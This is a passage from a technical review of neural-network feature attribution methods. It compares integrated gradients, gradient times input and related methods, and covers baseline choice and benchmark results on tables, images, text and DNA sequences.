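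The fifth requirement then selects the straight line. Rotating the axes gives new coordinates u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2. The input (1, 1) becomes (√2, 0), so v is zero at both the baseline and the input. Along the straight line, v stays at zero and gets no credit. The path that raises a first takes v up to 0.71 and back to zero, and for an output of u · v it gives v a score of −0.5. Averaging over both orders would cancel this score. Apollo Research gives a proof sketch with a different function, for which no path yields a negative score, so the scores cannot cancel.

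This argument is strongest inside a network, where a hidden layer's activations have no natural axes and can be described in any rotated coordinates. It is weaker for pixels, DNA letters and table columns, which have natural axes. Few users would want to replace age and income with mixtures of the two. For inputs, a more common reason to prefer the straight line is symmetry, which requires two features to get the same score if they have interchangeable roles in the model and their values are equal to each other in both the baseline and the input.

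Completeness also needs a technical condition. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the original claim, which required only that the function be differentiable almost everywhere, is false in general. Cantor's staircase function is a counterexample because it rises continuously from 0 to 1 but has zero slope almost everywhere, so the integral of its slope is 0. Ordinary ReLU networks do not behave like this.

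A more practical dispute is whether completeness is worth having. One commenter on Apollo Research's post saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline, and doubted that any sensible method could be complete. Someone replied in defence of completeness that scores without some fixed total are hard to regard as attributions. The impossibility theorem is relevant to this dispute because the two conditions it places on a method are completeness and linearity. A researcher who accepts both has to give up guarantees about local behaviour, at least when the baseline is distant and the model is unrestricted.

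### Dependence on the baseline

The five requirements do not determine the baseline. For the function g at x = 1, the score changes as follows:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

Each score is correct as a comparison with its own baseline, so a user who reports "the importance of x" without naming the baseline could justify a positive, zero or negative value.

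*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examines the choice of baseline for image classifiers and connects it to the problem of missingness, or what it means for a feature to be absent. Black is still a colour, and a network may treat it as evidence. Besides a constant colour, researchers have used blurred copies of the image, random noise, and the valid image that differs most from the input. Each represents absence differently. A blurred baseline, for instance, removes fine detail but keeps broad areas of colour, so if a network recognises an object by its colour, its output will differ little between the baseline and the input.

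Another method, expected gradients, averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data. This avoids dependence on one arbitrary image, but *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that it often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. This is probably because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, and two random photographs differ in their backgrounds as well as their objects.

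Apollo Research also found it difficult to choose a baseline inside a network. The average activation over a dataset, which looks like a natural baseline, is inconsistent between layers because a unit's output at its average input can differ from its average output. If a ReLU unit receives −1 on half of the data and 1 on the other half, its average input is 0 and its average output is 0.5, but its output at an input of 0 is 0. Scores that use the average input as a baseline therefore do not sum to the unit's deviation from its average output. A baseline of zero has the same problem with sigmoid units, which output 0.5 at an input of 0. The researchers write that they have no principled way to choose a baseline.

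### Gradients from flat stretches

Even with an agreed baseline, the average may come mostly from flat stretches of the path, where large gradients can cancel each other out. Walker and colleagues credit this observation to Miglani and colleagues (2020).

The function f(a, b) = min(5a, 1 + 2b − 2a) shows how much this can matter. Along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1 in the first fifth, where it depends only on a. It then stays at 1 for the remaining four fifths, where the gradient is (−2, 2). The first part adds 1 to a's attribution and nothing to b's, while the flat part adds −1.6 to a's and 1.6 to b's. Integrated gradients therefore give −0.6 to a and 1.6 to b, although the output rose only where b had no influence.

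Miglani and colleagues proposed Left-IG, which stops the path once the output reaches 90% of its final value. In the example, this removes the flat part and leaves all the credit with a. But the flat part also contains true information about the input. At (1, 1), lowering b by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.2, which a score computed only from the early part of the path would miss. Whether to discard those gradients therefore depends on the question being asked and, for large image classifiers, on whether the gradients reflect anything more than erratic local slopes.

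Integrated decision gradients, the weighted method of Walker and colleagues, keep the whole path. The researchers compared it with four other path methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using three networks and four measures, and it scored best in all twelve comparisons. Two of the measures are insertion and deletion. Insertion adds pixels to a blurred image, highest scores first, and records the probability of the class along the way. Deletion blackens pixels in the same order. For the network ResNet-101 the results on these two were:

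| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.498 | 0.181 |
| Left-IG | 0.535 | 0.148 |
| Integrated decision gradients | 0.592 | 0.108 |

The weighting accounts for only part of the gain. The method also places more of its steps where the output changes fastest. For one photograph, 31 of 50 steps fell in the first fifth of the path. In a separate comparison on the same network, weighting alone raised the insertion score from 0.513 to 0.546, and adding the uneven steps raised it to 0.586.

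The new weights can also break completeness, even when the output never decreases along the path. Walker and colleagues claim that the method keeps completeness in that case, but their formula gives a different result for f(x) = x at x = 2 with a baseline of 0. The output rises by 2, but the score is 4, the product of the gradient (1), the weight (2) and the distance (2). Users can still rank pixels by these scores, but can't read them as shares of the output.

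### Paths that adapt to the model or the image

Other methods replace the straight line with a different path. For a photograph, the line from black passes through dimmed copies of the picture, and for DNA it passes through sequences whose letters are only fractionally present. A model's outputs can be erratic on such inputs. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al., 2021) chooses the path step by step, changing the pixels with the smallest gradients first. This avoids some of the regions where large gradients add noise, and the path still ends at the input, so the scores remain complete.

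*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) changes the baseline as well as the path. It takes an example from another class and uses gradient descent to alter the input step by step until the network's internal representation of it resembles the example's. The altered input becomes the baseline, and the steps in reverse become the path. The scores are averaged over several examples to reduce the influence of any one arbitrary choice.

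They compared the maps with marked regions in ImageNet photographs, images of defective silicon wafers and CelebA face photographs. They measured agreement by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for a random ranking of pixels.

| Method | ImageNet | Wafers | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alone | 0.482 | 0.570 | 0.748 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.536 | 0.732 | 0.705 |
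| Guided integrated gradients | 0.599 | 0.758 | 0.653 |
| Expected gradients | 0.666 | 0.850 | 0.698 |
| IG² | 0.805 | 0.849 | 0.795 |

On CelebA, the plain gradient beat three path methods. Zhuo and Ge point to the black baseline, which hides black hair. This can't be the whole explanation, because expected gradients used real faces as baselines and also scored lower than the plain gradient. Unlike the plain gradient, all three path methods multiply by a difference in pixel values, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that multiplication from that of averaging. Also, the marked regions came from a separate face-parsing model and show where a person would look for an attribute, but the classifier may have used something else.

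For the wafers, Zhuo and Ge tested the baseline and the path separately. Replacing the black baseline with their own while keeping the straight line raised the score from 0.732 to 0.845. Adding their path raised it only to 0.849. The path helped more on a measure that adds pixels back in order of importance, raising the score from 0.842 to 0.898.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) change only the order in which parts of the image appear. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, they use singular value decomposition to split the difference between image and baseline into a sum of simple patterns ranked by size. The path introduces the large patterns, which usually carry the broad shapes in photographs, before the fine detail. On their hardware, this took about 16% longer than ordinary integrated gradients.

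Their main measure subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better. With the network ResNet-18 they found:

| Method | Pets | Flowers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.238 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.379 | 0.177 | 0.159 |
| IG² | 0.382 | 0.019 | 0.182 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.521 | 0.253 | 0.342 |

Integrated gradients beat gradient times input here and in the six other combinations of dataset and network that Kim and colleagues tried. So on photographs, averaging gradients along even a straight line does better by this measure than using a single gradient. IG² ranked less consistently, leading on most of the tests in the paper that introduced it but falling well below gradient times input on the flower photographs.

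A path that gradually removes blur beat the spectral path on the pets, 0.546 to 0.521. Kim and colleagues don't claim that their ordering guarantees faithful scores, and they point out that the straight line doesn't guarantee them either. In a small trial on text classification, their method performed nearly as well as ordinary integrated gradients only when they let the patterns overlap so much that the path was nearly straight.

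## Tests on tables, images and text with known answers

The examples so far were functions simple enough to work through by hand. To compare methods on trained networks, researchers need to know in advance which features matter. They usually generate data in which only certain features determine the label, train a network on it, and check whether an attribution method ranks those features first.

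The weakness of this design is that a network can predict the labels without using every feature the designer planted. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, drew a T-shaped block near the top left of an image for one class and an L-shaped block near the bottom right for the other, and counted the pixels of both positions as relevant in every image. A network that looks only at the top left can still classify every image, because an image without a T must belong to the other class. A correct attribution would then assign no score to about half of the planted pixels. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and one of their measures is only the share of the total score that falls on planted pixels, so an attribution can ignore some of them without doing worse on that measure.

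A network may also use features that the designer meant as noise, and a method that correctly gives those features high scores will then do worse on the test.

### A benchmark on tabular data

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compared gradient times input with four other methods on three artificial datasets. Each has 5,000 rows, 20 columns and three classes. A formula computes one score per class from the first five or six columns and adds random noise, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The other columns have no influence on the label. The three datasets differ in the formulas:

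- linear, where each score is a weighted sum of five columns;
- sparse nonlinear, with scores such as sin(x₀) + x₁² and x₂x₃ + x₄;
- interaction, with scores such as x₀x₁ + x₂, using six columns in all.

For each dataset, Katakam trained a ReLU network with four hidden layers, applied every method to the test rows the network classified correctly, and repeated this with four random seeds. LIME, one of the methods, fits a linear model to the network's outputs on perturbed copies of the row. In the table, the first number in each cell is the rank correlation with the true attributions (higher is better), and the second is the share of the total score that falls on noise columns (lower is better).

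| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.521 / 0.299 | 0.400 / 0.461 | 0.431 / 0.536 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 / 0.245 | 0.403 / 0.453 | 0.432 / 0.526 |
| SHAP | 0.642 / 0.160 | 0.511 / 0.409 | 0.466 / 0.496 |
| LIME | 0.696 / 0.172 | 0.358 / 0.619 | 0.230 / 0.629 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 / 0.066 | 0.516 / 0.244 | 0.534 / 0.402 |

Gradient times input took about 0.01 seconds per dataset, integrated gradients 2 seconds, LIME 15 and SHAP 33. The two gradient methods performed about equally well on the nonlinear tasks. Integrated gradients had a slightly higher rank correlation on the linear task, but the difference was smaller than the spread between seeds. The two methods would agree on an exactly linear model, so any real gap there must come from nonlinearity in the trained network, which integrated gradients partly smooth out by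 averaging.

The answer key for the nonlinear tasks favours gradient times input, because Katakam computed the true attributions by multiplying each feature by the slope of the true formula. At x₀ = 1.57, for example, sin(x₀) is at its peak of 1 but its slope is close to 0, so the key has the same saturation problem and assigns x₀ almost no attribution for that term. With a perfectly trained network, gradient times input would score perfectly and integrated gradients would score lower. The two methods tied, which suggests that the real network's slopes approximated the true ones poorly.

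The linear key has a different flaw because it uses only a feature's weight in the winning class, while the label depends on the differences between the three scores. If a column has a weight of 1.5 in all three formulas, the key counts it as important, although the network doesn't need it to predict the label.

The rank correlations also understate how well the methods rank the columns. In the linear data, all 15 noise columns have a true score of exactly zero, but a real method gives each a slightly different value. With the usual treatment of ties, even a method that ranks the other five columns perfectly and above the noise reaches only 0.76. Putting those five in random order, still above the noise, would lower this to about 0.74, so the measure mostly shows whether noise columns rank below informative ones.

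AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, is gradient times input with a filter based on the covariance of gradients across the training data. The name refers to the average gradient outer product, the matrix

M = average of g gᵀ over the training rows,

where g is the gradient of the predicted class's logit. Directions in which gradients are consistently large have large eigenvalues in M. The method drops every direction whose eigenvalue is at most 1% of the largest, multiplies the gradient of the row being explained by what remains of M, and then multiplies each entry by the feature's distance from its training mean.

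Suppose half the training rows have the gradient (2, 0.3) and the other half (2, −0.3). The mean squares of the entries are 4 and 0.09, and the products of the two entries average to zero, so the filter multiplies the first entry by 4 and the second by 0.09. This turns (2, 0.3) into (8, 0.027), and the second feature's slope falls from 15% of the first to 0.3%. Katakam attributes the low noise shares to dropping directions, but in one run on the interaction data the filter dropped only one direction of 20. Most of the gain there must come from reweighting the other 19.

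The filter has a drawback that would hardly show up in tests on these datasets. A column that matters in one row out of 200 has a small mean square, so it gets almost no credit, even in the row where it decides the output. In a table of loan applications, such a column might record past bankruptcies.

It is also unclear how much of the credit given to the noise columns is error. The networks got every training label right, including those that random noise had changed. The informative columns cannot predict these changes, so a network has to memorise individual rows, and the noise columns help it tell rows apart. Some of the credit that gradient times input gives the noise columns may therefore correctly describe the network. A filter that removes this credit brings the scores closer to the formula behind the data, but possibly further from what the network computes. Shuffling the noise columns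 and rerunning the network would show how much it relies on them. In Katakam's retraining tests on two real datasets, where no formula was available, the five methods performed almost equally well.

### Features that only cancel noise

Suppressor variables are features that carry no information about the target on their own but still improve a model's predictions. The second sensor in the earlier example was one, because it recorded only the noise in the first. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) develops an argument that Haufe and colleagues made in 2014 and gives a medical example in which sex is the suppressor variable. A blood marker tracks a disease that is equally common in both sexes, but the marker's normal level differs between them.

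To put numbers on this, let the marker equal the severity of the disease plus 4 times a code for sex, which is 1 or −1. The best model is then

f = marker − 4 · sex,

which recovers the severity exactly. Sex has a weight four times as large as the marker's, though knowing someone's sex says nothing about whether they are ill. Two patients with the same severity of 2 get these scores:

| Sex code | Marker | Score of marker | Score of sex | Output |
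|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| −1 | −2 | −2 | 4 | 2 |

The model is linear, so gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give the same scores. For the second patient, sex appears to be the only reason for the diagnosis, and the marker appears to count against it. Recoding sex as 10 and −10 would shrink its weight from −4 to −0.4 but leave its score unchanged, so only the plain gradient depends on the units here.

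Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the general case for two features with normally distributed noise. If the noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the suppressor's weight is −c · s₁/s₂ times that of the informative feature. It is zero only when the noise is uncorrelated, and it can be more than twice the informative feature's weight. SHAP, LIME and tests that shuffle a feature also credited the suppressor. Their printed formula for integrated gradients contains squared feature values, which can't be right for a linear model, where the score is the weight times the feature's distance from its baseline. Their conclusion still holds with the corrected formula, because that product is zero only if the feature equals its baseline value.

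The methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero all use the training data as well as the model. The simplest, from Haufe and colleagues, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. Sex does not covary with severity, so it scores zero.

Whether the large score is an error depends on what the reader wants to learn. Wilming and colleagues argue that people assume an "important" feature is statistically related to the target, and would require such a relationship before calling any feature important. A clinician who sees the scores above may conclude that sex affects the risk of disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that following advice to change a suppressor would not affect the target in the real world. It also points out that a model may use an attribute only to remove related variance from other variables, so a high score for sex is not necessarily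 a sign of discrimination.

However, the model does use sex. If a clerk enters the wrong sex for the first patient, the output jumps from 2 to 10. A method that scored sex at zero would be a poor guide for an engineer deciding which inputs to check. As with the two sensors, the scores describe the model correctly but are misleading about the data. Gradient times input and integrated gradients share this limit, so suppressors give no reason to prefer either method.

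Image backgrounds can also act as suppressors, since a network can use the surroundings to estimate and subtract the lighting on an object. Wilming and colleagues (2021) trained linear classifiers on 8 × 8 pixel images. The signal was in two corners, and a distracting pattern overlapped one of them and filled a third. LRP assigned more importance to the corner with only the distractor than to the corner with only the signal. On a one-layer linear model, the simplest LRP rule is equivalent to gradient times input.

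Clark and colleagues then tested 16 attribution methods on larger images and nonlinear tasks. Blurring the background noise made neighbouring pixels correlated, which created suppressors. On the linear task, logistic regression reached 100% accuracy with blurred noise and 90% with unblurred noise, even though the signal was stronger in the unblurred images. But most methods assigned less of their attribution to the shapes when the background was correlated. When the shapes moved and rotated, a simple edge filter, which doesn't use the network at all, outperformed nearly all the methods.

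The 16 methods included integrated gradients, saliency, DeepLIFT and LRP, but not gradient times input. Results varied so much that Clark and colleagues did not name a best method. PatternNet, a method designed to ignore suppressors, did well on the linear task but less well on most nonlinear ones. Researchers have kept working on the problem, for instance in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025).

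### Image grids

A test designer can cut some of a network's connections so that known parts of the input cannot affect the output. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) did this with grids of four ImageNet photographs. It built on an existing test, the grid pointing game, which measures the share of the positive score for a class that falls on the photograph of that class. Spreading the score evenly over the grid gives 25%. But in the ordinary version the network receives all four photographs, and if two of them show dogs of different breeds, it may really use features of one dog as evidence for the other's breed.

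Rao and colleagues therefore ran each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave it its own classification head. The other three photographs then cannot influence its score, so any credit they receive is wrong. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both passed almost perfectly. This was almost guaranteed, because the derivative for a disconnected pixel is zero at the input and everywhere on the integration path. Grad-CAM failed because it averages gradients over the whole grid, and so it highlighted a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner.

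On the ordinary grids, where the answer is less certain, the two methods again performed alike. At the pixel level, both were close to an even spread of attribution. When Rao and colleagues instead applied them to the last convolutional layer, which leaves only the final part of the network to explain, both located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from explaining less of the network.

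The two methods differed only after Rao and colleagues blurred the finished maps, which takes much less computation than SmoothGrad's repeated gradients. On VGG11, blurring greatly improved both methods. Integrated gradients at the pixel level, blurred with a 257-pixel-wide kernel on 448 × 448 images, outperformed Grad-CAM at the final layer. On ResNet-18, blurring helped integrated gradients but not gradient times input.

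Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation, which recentres activations around zero, caused the difference. ResNet-18 has batch normalisation layers, but their VGG11 did not. Recentring makes the sign of an activation nearly arbitrary, so the sign no longer shows whether the activation counts for or against the class. That information moves into the biases. When they repeated the test on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, blurring did not help gradient times input either.

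Blurring sums the scores in a neighbourhood, which helps if the sum approximates that region's contribution to the logit. Gradient times input omits the bias term B(x) described earlier, so the approximation fails when much of the evidence comes from the biases. Integrated gradients include the biases' effects.

### An additive climate benchmark

Mamalakis and colleagues used data with a known numerical contribution for every feature, which tests the size and sign of a score as well as its location. Their benchmark, introduced in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021), is a regression task whose target is a sum of separate functions, one per input:

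F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + Cₙ(xₙ)

If each function is zero at zero, the true contribution of feature i is Cᵢ(xᵢ). For a network that has learned F exactly, integrated gradients with a zero baseline give this value, because completeness applies to each function separately. Gradient times input instead gives xᵢ · Cᵢ′(xᵢ). Thresholds and saturation distort this value, as described earlier.

In theory, integrated gradients should do at least as well as gradient times input here, and their advantage should grow the more the functions curve. But the additive design rules out the harder disputes, because features never interact and so every path from the baseline divides the output in the same way. Mamalakis and colleagues also concluded that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad may be suitable for estimating sensitivity, but that sensitivity differs from attribution.

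All this assumes that the network has learned the target function. A follow-up with convolutional networks, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), treats nearly perfect training as a condition for using the planted answer, and its network classified slightly more than 99% of test images correctly. By that standard, the 84 to 85% that Katakam's networks reached on the nonlinear tasks is low, although label noise explains at least part of the shortfall. High accuracy is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that the network has learned the target function. The network that reads only the top left corner in the T-and-L task would be 100% accurate, and when neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated, a network can rely more on one and less on another with little effect on its predictions.

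### Planted words in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested directly whether their models used the planted features. They inserted artificial words into film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one word determined the label. In the second, two words both had to be present, and in the third, the order of two words determined the label. The altered examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-word rules, they also inserted single special words into ordinary examples without changing the label, so that neither word reliably predicted the label by itself.

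They then trained one model on the mixed data and another on the original data, and tested both on data in which only the planted words predicted the label. The first model was almost 100% accurate, while the second was 50% accurate, no better than guessing. The first model must therefore have used the planted words.

For each text, Bastings and colleagues took as many top-ranked words as the rule involves and recorded what fraction of them were planted. They tested two kinds of network, an LSTM, which reads a text word by word, and BERT, an early transformer. Averaged over three datasets and three rules, their results were:

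| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| LIME, 3,000 perturbed texts | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Both versions of integrated gradients here explain the logit. The placeholder is the unknown-word token for the LSTM and the mask token for BERT.

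Neither gradient times input nor zero-baseline integrated gradients was consistently better on the LSTM. For the ordered pair in short film reviews, gradient times input found 92% of the planted words and integrated gradients found 83%. For the word that counts only when another word is present, tested in long reviews, gradient times input found 35% and integrated gradients 67%. Katakam's tables, from five years later, also show near ties, with integrated gradients occasionally ahead.

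On BERT, the two methods had identical precision in all nine settings, whether integrated gradients used 100 steps or 1,000. A possible reason is that BERT normalises each word's vector near the start of the network, which removes most of the information about its length. If scaling all the vectors by t leaves the output unchanged, then f(tx) = f(x), and differentiating gives

∇f(tx) = ∇f(x) / t

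Every gradient on the line from zero then points in the same direction, so adding up 100 of them multiplies all the scores by the same constant and doesn't change their ranking. The output also stays the same along this line, so there is no difference in output to divide among the scores. A placeholder baseline changes the vectors' direction as well as their length, which would explain why it helped in most settings.

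The simplest method worked best for BERT. Each word is a vector with hundreds of entries, and its gradient has just as many. Using the length of the gradient found nearly all the planted words, while using the signed average of its entries found only 0.34 to 0.46 of them, because positive and negative entries cancelled. Gradient times input also adds up signed terms, so it probably loses information in the same way. The length of a gradient shows which words the output is sensitive to, which can be enough for a developer looking for a suspicious word, but it doesn't show which class they favour. On the LSTM, though, gradient length scored only about 0.5 on most of the two-word rules, which is what a method would score by finding one word of each pair.

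## Tests on DNA sequences with known motifs

Transcription factors are proteins that help switch genes on and off. Each binds to short DNA patterns called motifs. The factor TAL1, for example, binds to a motif whose core is CAGATG. Factors often work together, and a motif can matter at one position and do little at another, so finding CAGATG somewhere in a genome is weak evidence that it has a function there.

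Transcription factors bind to motifs in DNA, but a cell packs most of its DNA too tightly for them to reach. Laboratory methods such as DNase-seq and ATAC-seq locate the accessible stretches, which differ between cell types. Researchers train networks to predict from the DNA letters alone whether a stretch is accessible. If an attribution method works, it should give the highest scores to the letters in the motifs that the network relies on.

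*inMOTIFin* (2025) explains that researchers commonly test their tools on simulated sequences because nobody knows all the working motifs in a real genome. Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT this way, using motifs for the transcription factors TAL1 and GATA1 that they sampled from statistical models. Such simulations usually scatter motifs through random DNA, so researchers know exactly where the motifs are, but the sequences lack the positions and combinations that motifs have in real DNA.

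### Putting real motifs back in place

Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, kept the real arrangement of motifs and scrambled everything else. For each of five human cell lines, they took 400-letter stretches centred on accessible sites as positive examples. The negative examples were stretches that are accessible in some other cell type but not in this one. They then built the simulated sequences in four steps:

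1. One program searched for motifs that are more common in the positive examples, and another located every occurrence in both sets.
2. They shuffled each positive sequence in a way that preserves how often each pair of letters occurs side by side, then copied the original motif occurrences back to their original positions.
3. For each negative sequence, they used a shuffled positive sequence as the background and inserted the negative sequence's own motifs. This prevents a network from telling the classes apart by their overall share of G and C.
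4. They searched the finished sequences again to record any motifs that the shuffling had created by chance.

Both classes contain motifs, so a network has to learn which positions and combinations matter. Prakash and colleagues further trained two published networks, DeepSEA Beluga and Basset, on the simulated data. They also trained a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that compares sequences by the short, gapped patterns they share. The DeepSEA networks had areas under the ROC curve of 0.80 to 0.85, and the Basset networks 0.77 to 0.81. These are well below a perfect score of 1, so the networks probably don't use some of the motifs in the answer key.

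Prakash and colleagues compared 19 attribution algorithms, all applied to the logit. They ranked the 400 positions in each sequence by the absolute value of their scores and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of top-ranked positions that lie inside motifs, and recall is the share of motif positions that are among the top-ranked. If motifs cover 40 of the 400 positions, a random ranking gets about 0.10 and a perfect one gets 1. For each cell line, they averaged this area over the 10,000 training sequences that the DeepSEA network most strongly predicted to be accessible.

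The test ranks scores by absolute value, so a method could get every sign wrong and still do just as well. This matters because methods do disagree about signs. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) compares integrated gradients, a variant of DeepLIFT and in silico mutagenesis on one network and the same five sequences, and shows them giving the same letters scores of opposite sign.

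### A single gradient sometimes wins

DeepLIFT tended to rank first, with in silico mutagenesis slightly behind. Prakash and colleagues had not expected mutagenesis to rank lower, since it directly measures how the network responds to each change. They suggest that changing a single letter may not disrupt a motif enough to affect the output. Alternatively, some motifs in the answer key may have no effect in their context, in which case mutagenesis was right to give them low scores.

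Prakash and colleagues report that integrated gradients occasionally did worse than gradient times input, even though it used 400 gradients per sequence (20 baselines with 20 steps each) instead of one. This is surprising because the test used the network's most confident predictions, where one would expect saturation to be common, and *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025), a review of applications in genetics, presents integrated gradients as a way to mitigate saturation. Since the losses were only occasional, the benchmark is not evidence that a single gradient is usually better on DNA.

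Too few integration steps are unlikely to explain the losses, because ten steps gave nearly the same results as twenty. A completeness check would test this more directly.

The two methods also used different baselines. Gradient times input implicitly compares the sequence with zeros, while integrated gradients compared it with shuffled sequences. The shuffled baselines probably helped integrated gradients, because they clearly improved DeepLIFT in the same benchmark. To isolate the effect of averaging gradients along the path, one could multiply the single gradient at the real sequence by the differences between that sequence and the same 20 shuffled sequences. Any remaining gap between the methods would come from the averaging.

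### Letters that are half A and half G

Prakash and colleagues suspect that the straight path from the baseline to the real sequence causes the problem. If the baseline has an A at some position and the real sequence has a G, the halfway point has 0.5 in the A slot and 0.5 in the G slot. No training sequence looks like this, so the training data doesn't determine how the network responds to it.

A small example shows how this can distort the scores. Suppose the baseline reads AC and the input reads GT, and the network's output includes the term

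6 · A₁ · G₁ · T₂

where A₁ is the value in the A slot of position 1, and so on. In a real sequence, A₁ and G₁ can't both be 1, so the term is always zero and has no influence on any real prediction. At the midpoint of the path all three values are 0.5, and the term adds 0.75 to the output. Integrated gradients then lower the score of position 1 by 1 and raise the score of position 2 by 1. These errors cancel in the sum, so a completeness check can't detect them. Gradient times input gives the term a score of zero at both positions.

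Gradient times input can also make this kind of error. The term 6 · G₁ · (1 − G₁) is zero for every real sequence too, but its slope at G₁ = 1 is −6, so gradient times input lowers the score of position 1 by 6. The term's slope averages to zero on the path from A to G, so integrated gradients are unaffected. Even at a real sequence, a derivative with respect to a letter describes a fractional change to that letter. Experiments are needed to show which kind of error is more common in trained networks.

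For the A549 cell line, Prakash and colleagues plotted the logits at several points between the shuffled and the original sequences. The logits did not change smoothly, and at some points they were further from the original sequences' logits than the shuffled sequences' logits were. So the network does behave unexpectedly on fractional letters. The ranking of the methods also fits this explanation, because DeepLIFT did best with the same kind of shuffled baseline and never runs the network on a fractional mixture of two sequences. But DeepLIFT also uses different rules to pass scores through the network, so its success can't be attributed only to avoiding these mixtures.

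The link between erratic logits and poor motif scores is still speculation. Prakash and colleagues call it that in the body of their paper, although the abstract calls the path the "likely" cause. They did not try another path. One could also test the idea on the existing path, by checking whether integrated gradients' motif scores drop most on the sequences with the most erratic logits.

### A different path for splicing

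*Enhanced Integrated Gradients* (Jha, Aicher and colleagues, 2020) replaced the straight path, and Prakash and colleagues cite its results in support. Jha and colleagues' network predicts splicing, in which a cell cuts segments out of an RNA copy of a gene and joins the rest. Given three neighbouring segments called exons, it predicts how often a tissue keeps the middle one. Its inputs are 1,357 numerical features, such as motif counts and how conserved a region is between species.

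To keep the path close to real data, Jha and colleagues tried three alternatives. One moves between neighbouring training examples. The other two use an autoencoder, a network that compresses each example and then reconstructs it. One of these follows a straight line in the compressed space, the other follows a path through neighbours there, and both translate the result back into features. Jha and colleagues then grouped related features into 781 sets and counted the sets with significantly larger scores for exons regulated in the brain than for a random sample of exons.

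| Baseline | Straight path | Alternative paths |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 24, 85 and 488 |
| Zero in the compressed space, translated back | 73 | 354 to 534 |
| Typical exons that every tissue keeps | 621 | similar to the straight path |

With an all-zero baseline, the straight path found no sets and the plain gradient found three. Changing the path helped a great deal, but so did changing the baseline while keeping the straight path. With typical exons as the baseline, the choice of path hardly affected the number of sets. An all-zero baseline is a poor choice here because it describes, among other things, an exon of length zero.

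These results give only limited support to the explanation by Prakash and colleagues, who already used shuffled DNA as the baseline and still found that integrated gradients did worse. However, the path could matter more for DNA letters than for splicing features, because a value halfway between two exon lengths is a possible exon length, but no letter is halfway between A and G.

Jha and colleagues also had no ground truth for which features matter. They acknowledge that finding more significant features isn't necessarily better. When they retrained networks on the selected features, the networks predicted splicing about equally well for all selections with more than about 70 to 100 sets.

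### Why shuffled baselines work better

In the benchmark by Prakash and colleagues, DeepLIFT consistently did better with several shuffled sequences as baselines than with all zeros. The choice of baseline mattered more than the choice between DeepLIFT's two rules for passing scores through the network. One of these rules, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative influences on a unit separately, so inputs that cancel each other still get credit. In the older TAL1 and GATA1 simulation, RevealCancel gave every strong TAL1 match a positive score in sequences containing both motifs. In the more realistic benchmark by Prakash and colleagues, it was at best slightly better than the simpler Rescale rule.

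A shuffled sequence is a natural baseline for the absence of motifs. Like the sequences the network was trained on, it has one whole letter at each position. It also has the same letter composition as the original, so composition contributes little to the difference between the network's outputs for the two sequences. Because shuffling breaks up most of the motifs, the difference mainly reflects them. With an all-zero baseline, the scores also reflect the network's response to an input that isn't DNA.

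If all four letters are equally common, a single shuffled baseline matches the original sequence at about a quarter of positions by chance, and those positions score zero even inside a motif. Shuffling may also create a new motif. With 20 shuffled sequences, each position matches about five on average, so it loses roughly a quarter of its score instead of all of it, and a chance motif in one baseline has little effect. Prakash and colleagues found that results improved as they added shuffled sequences, but little beyond 20.

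### Why Grad-CAM failed

According to Prakash and colleagues, an earlier benchmark by Zheng and colleagues found that a variant of Grad-CAM does well on DNA. This variant computes Grad-CAM at the first convolutional layer instead of the last and multiplies the result by the input gradients. It did poorly in the new benchmark, especially on the DeepSEA network. Standard Grad-CAM at the last layer also did poorly.

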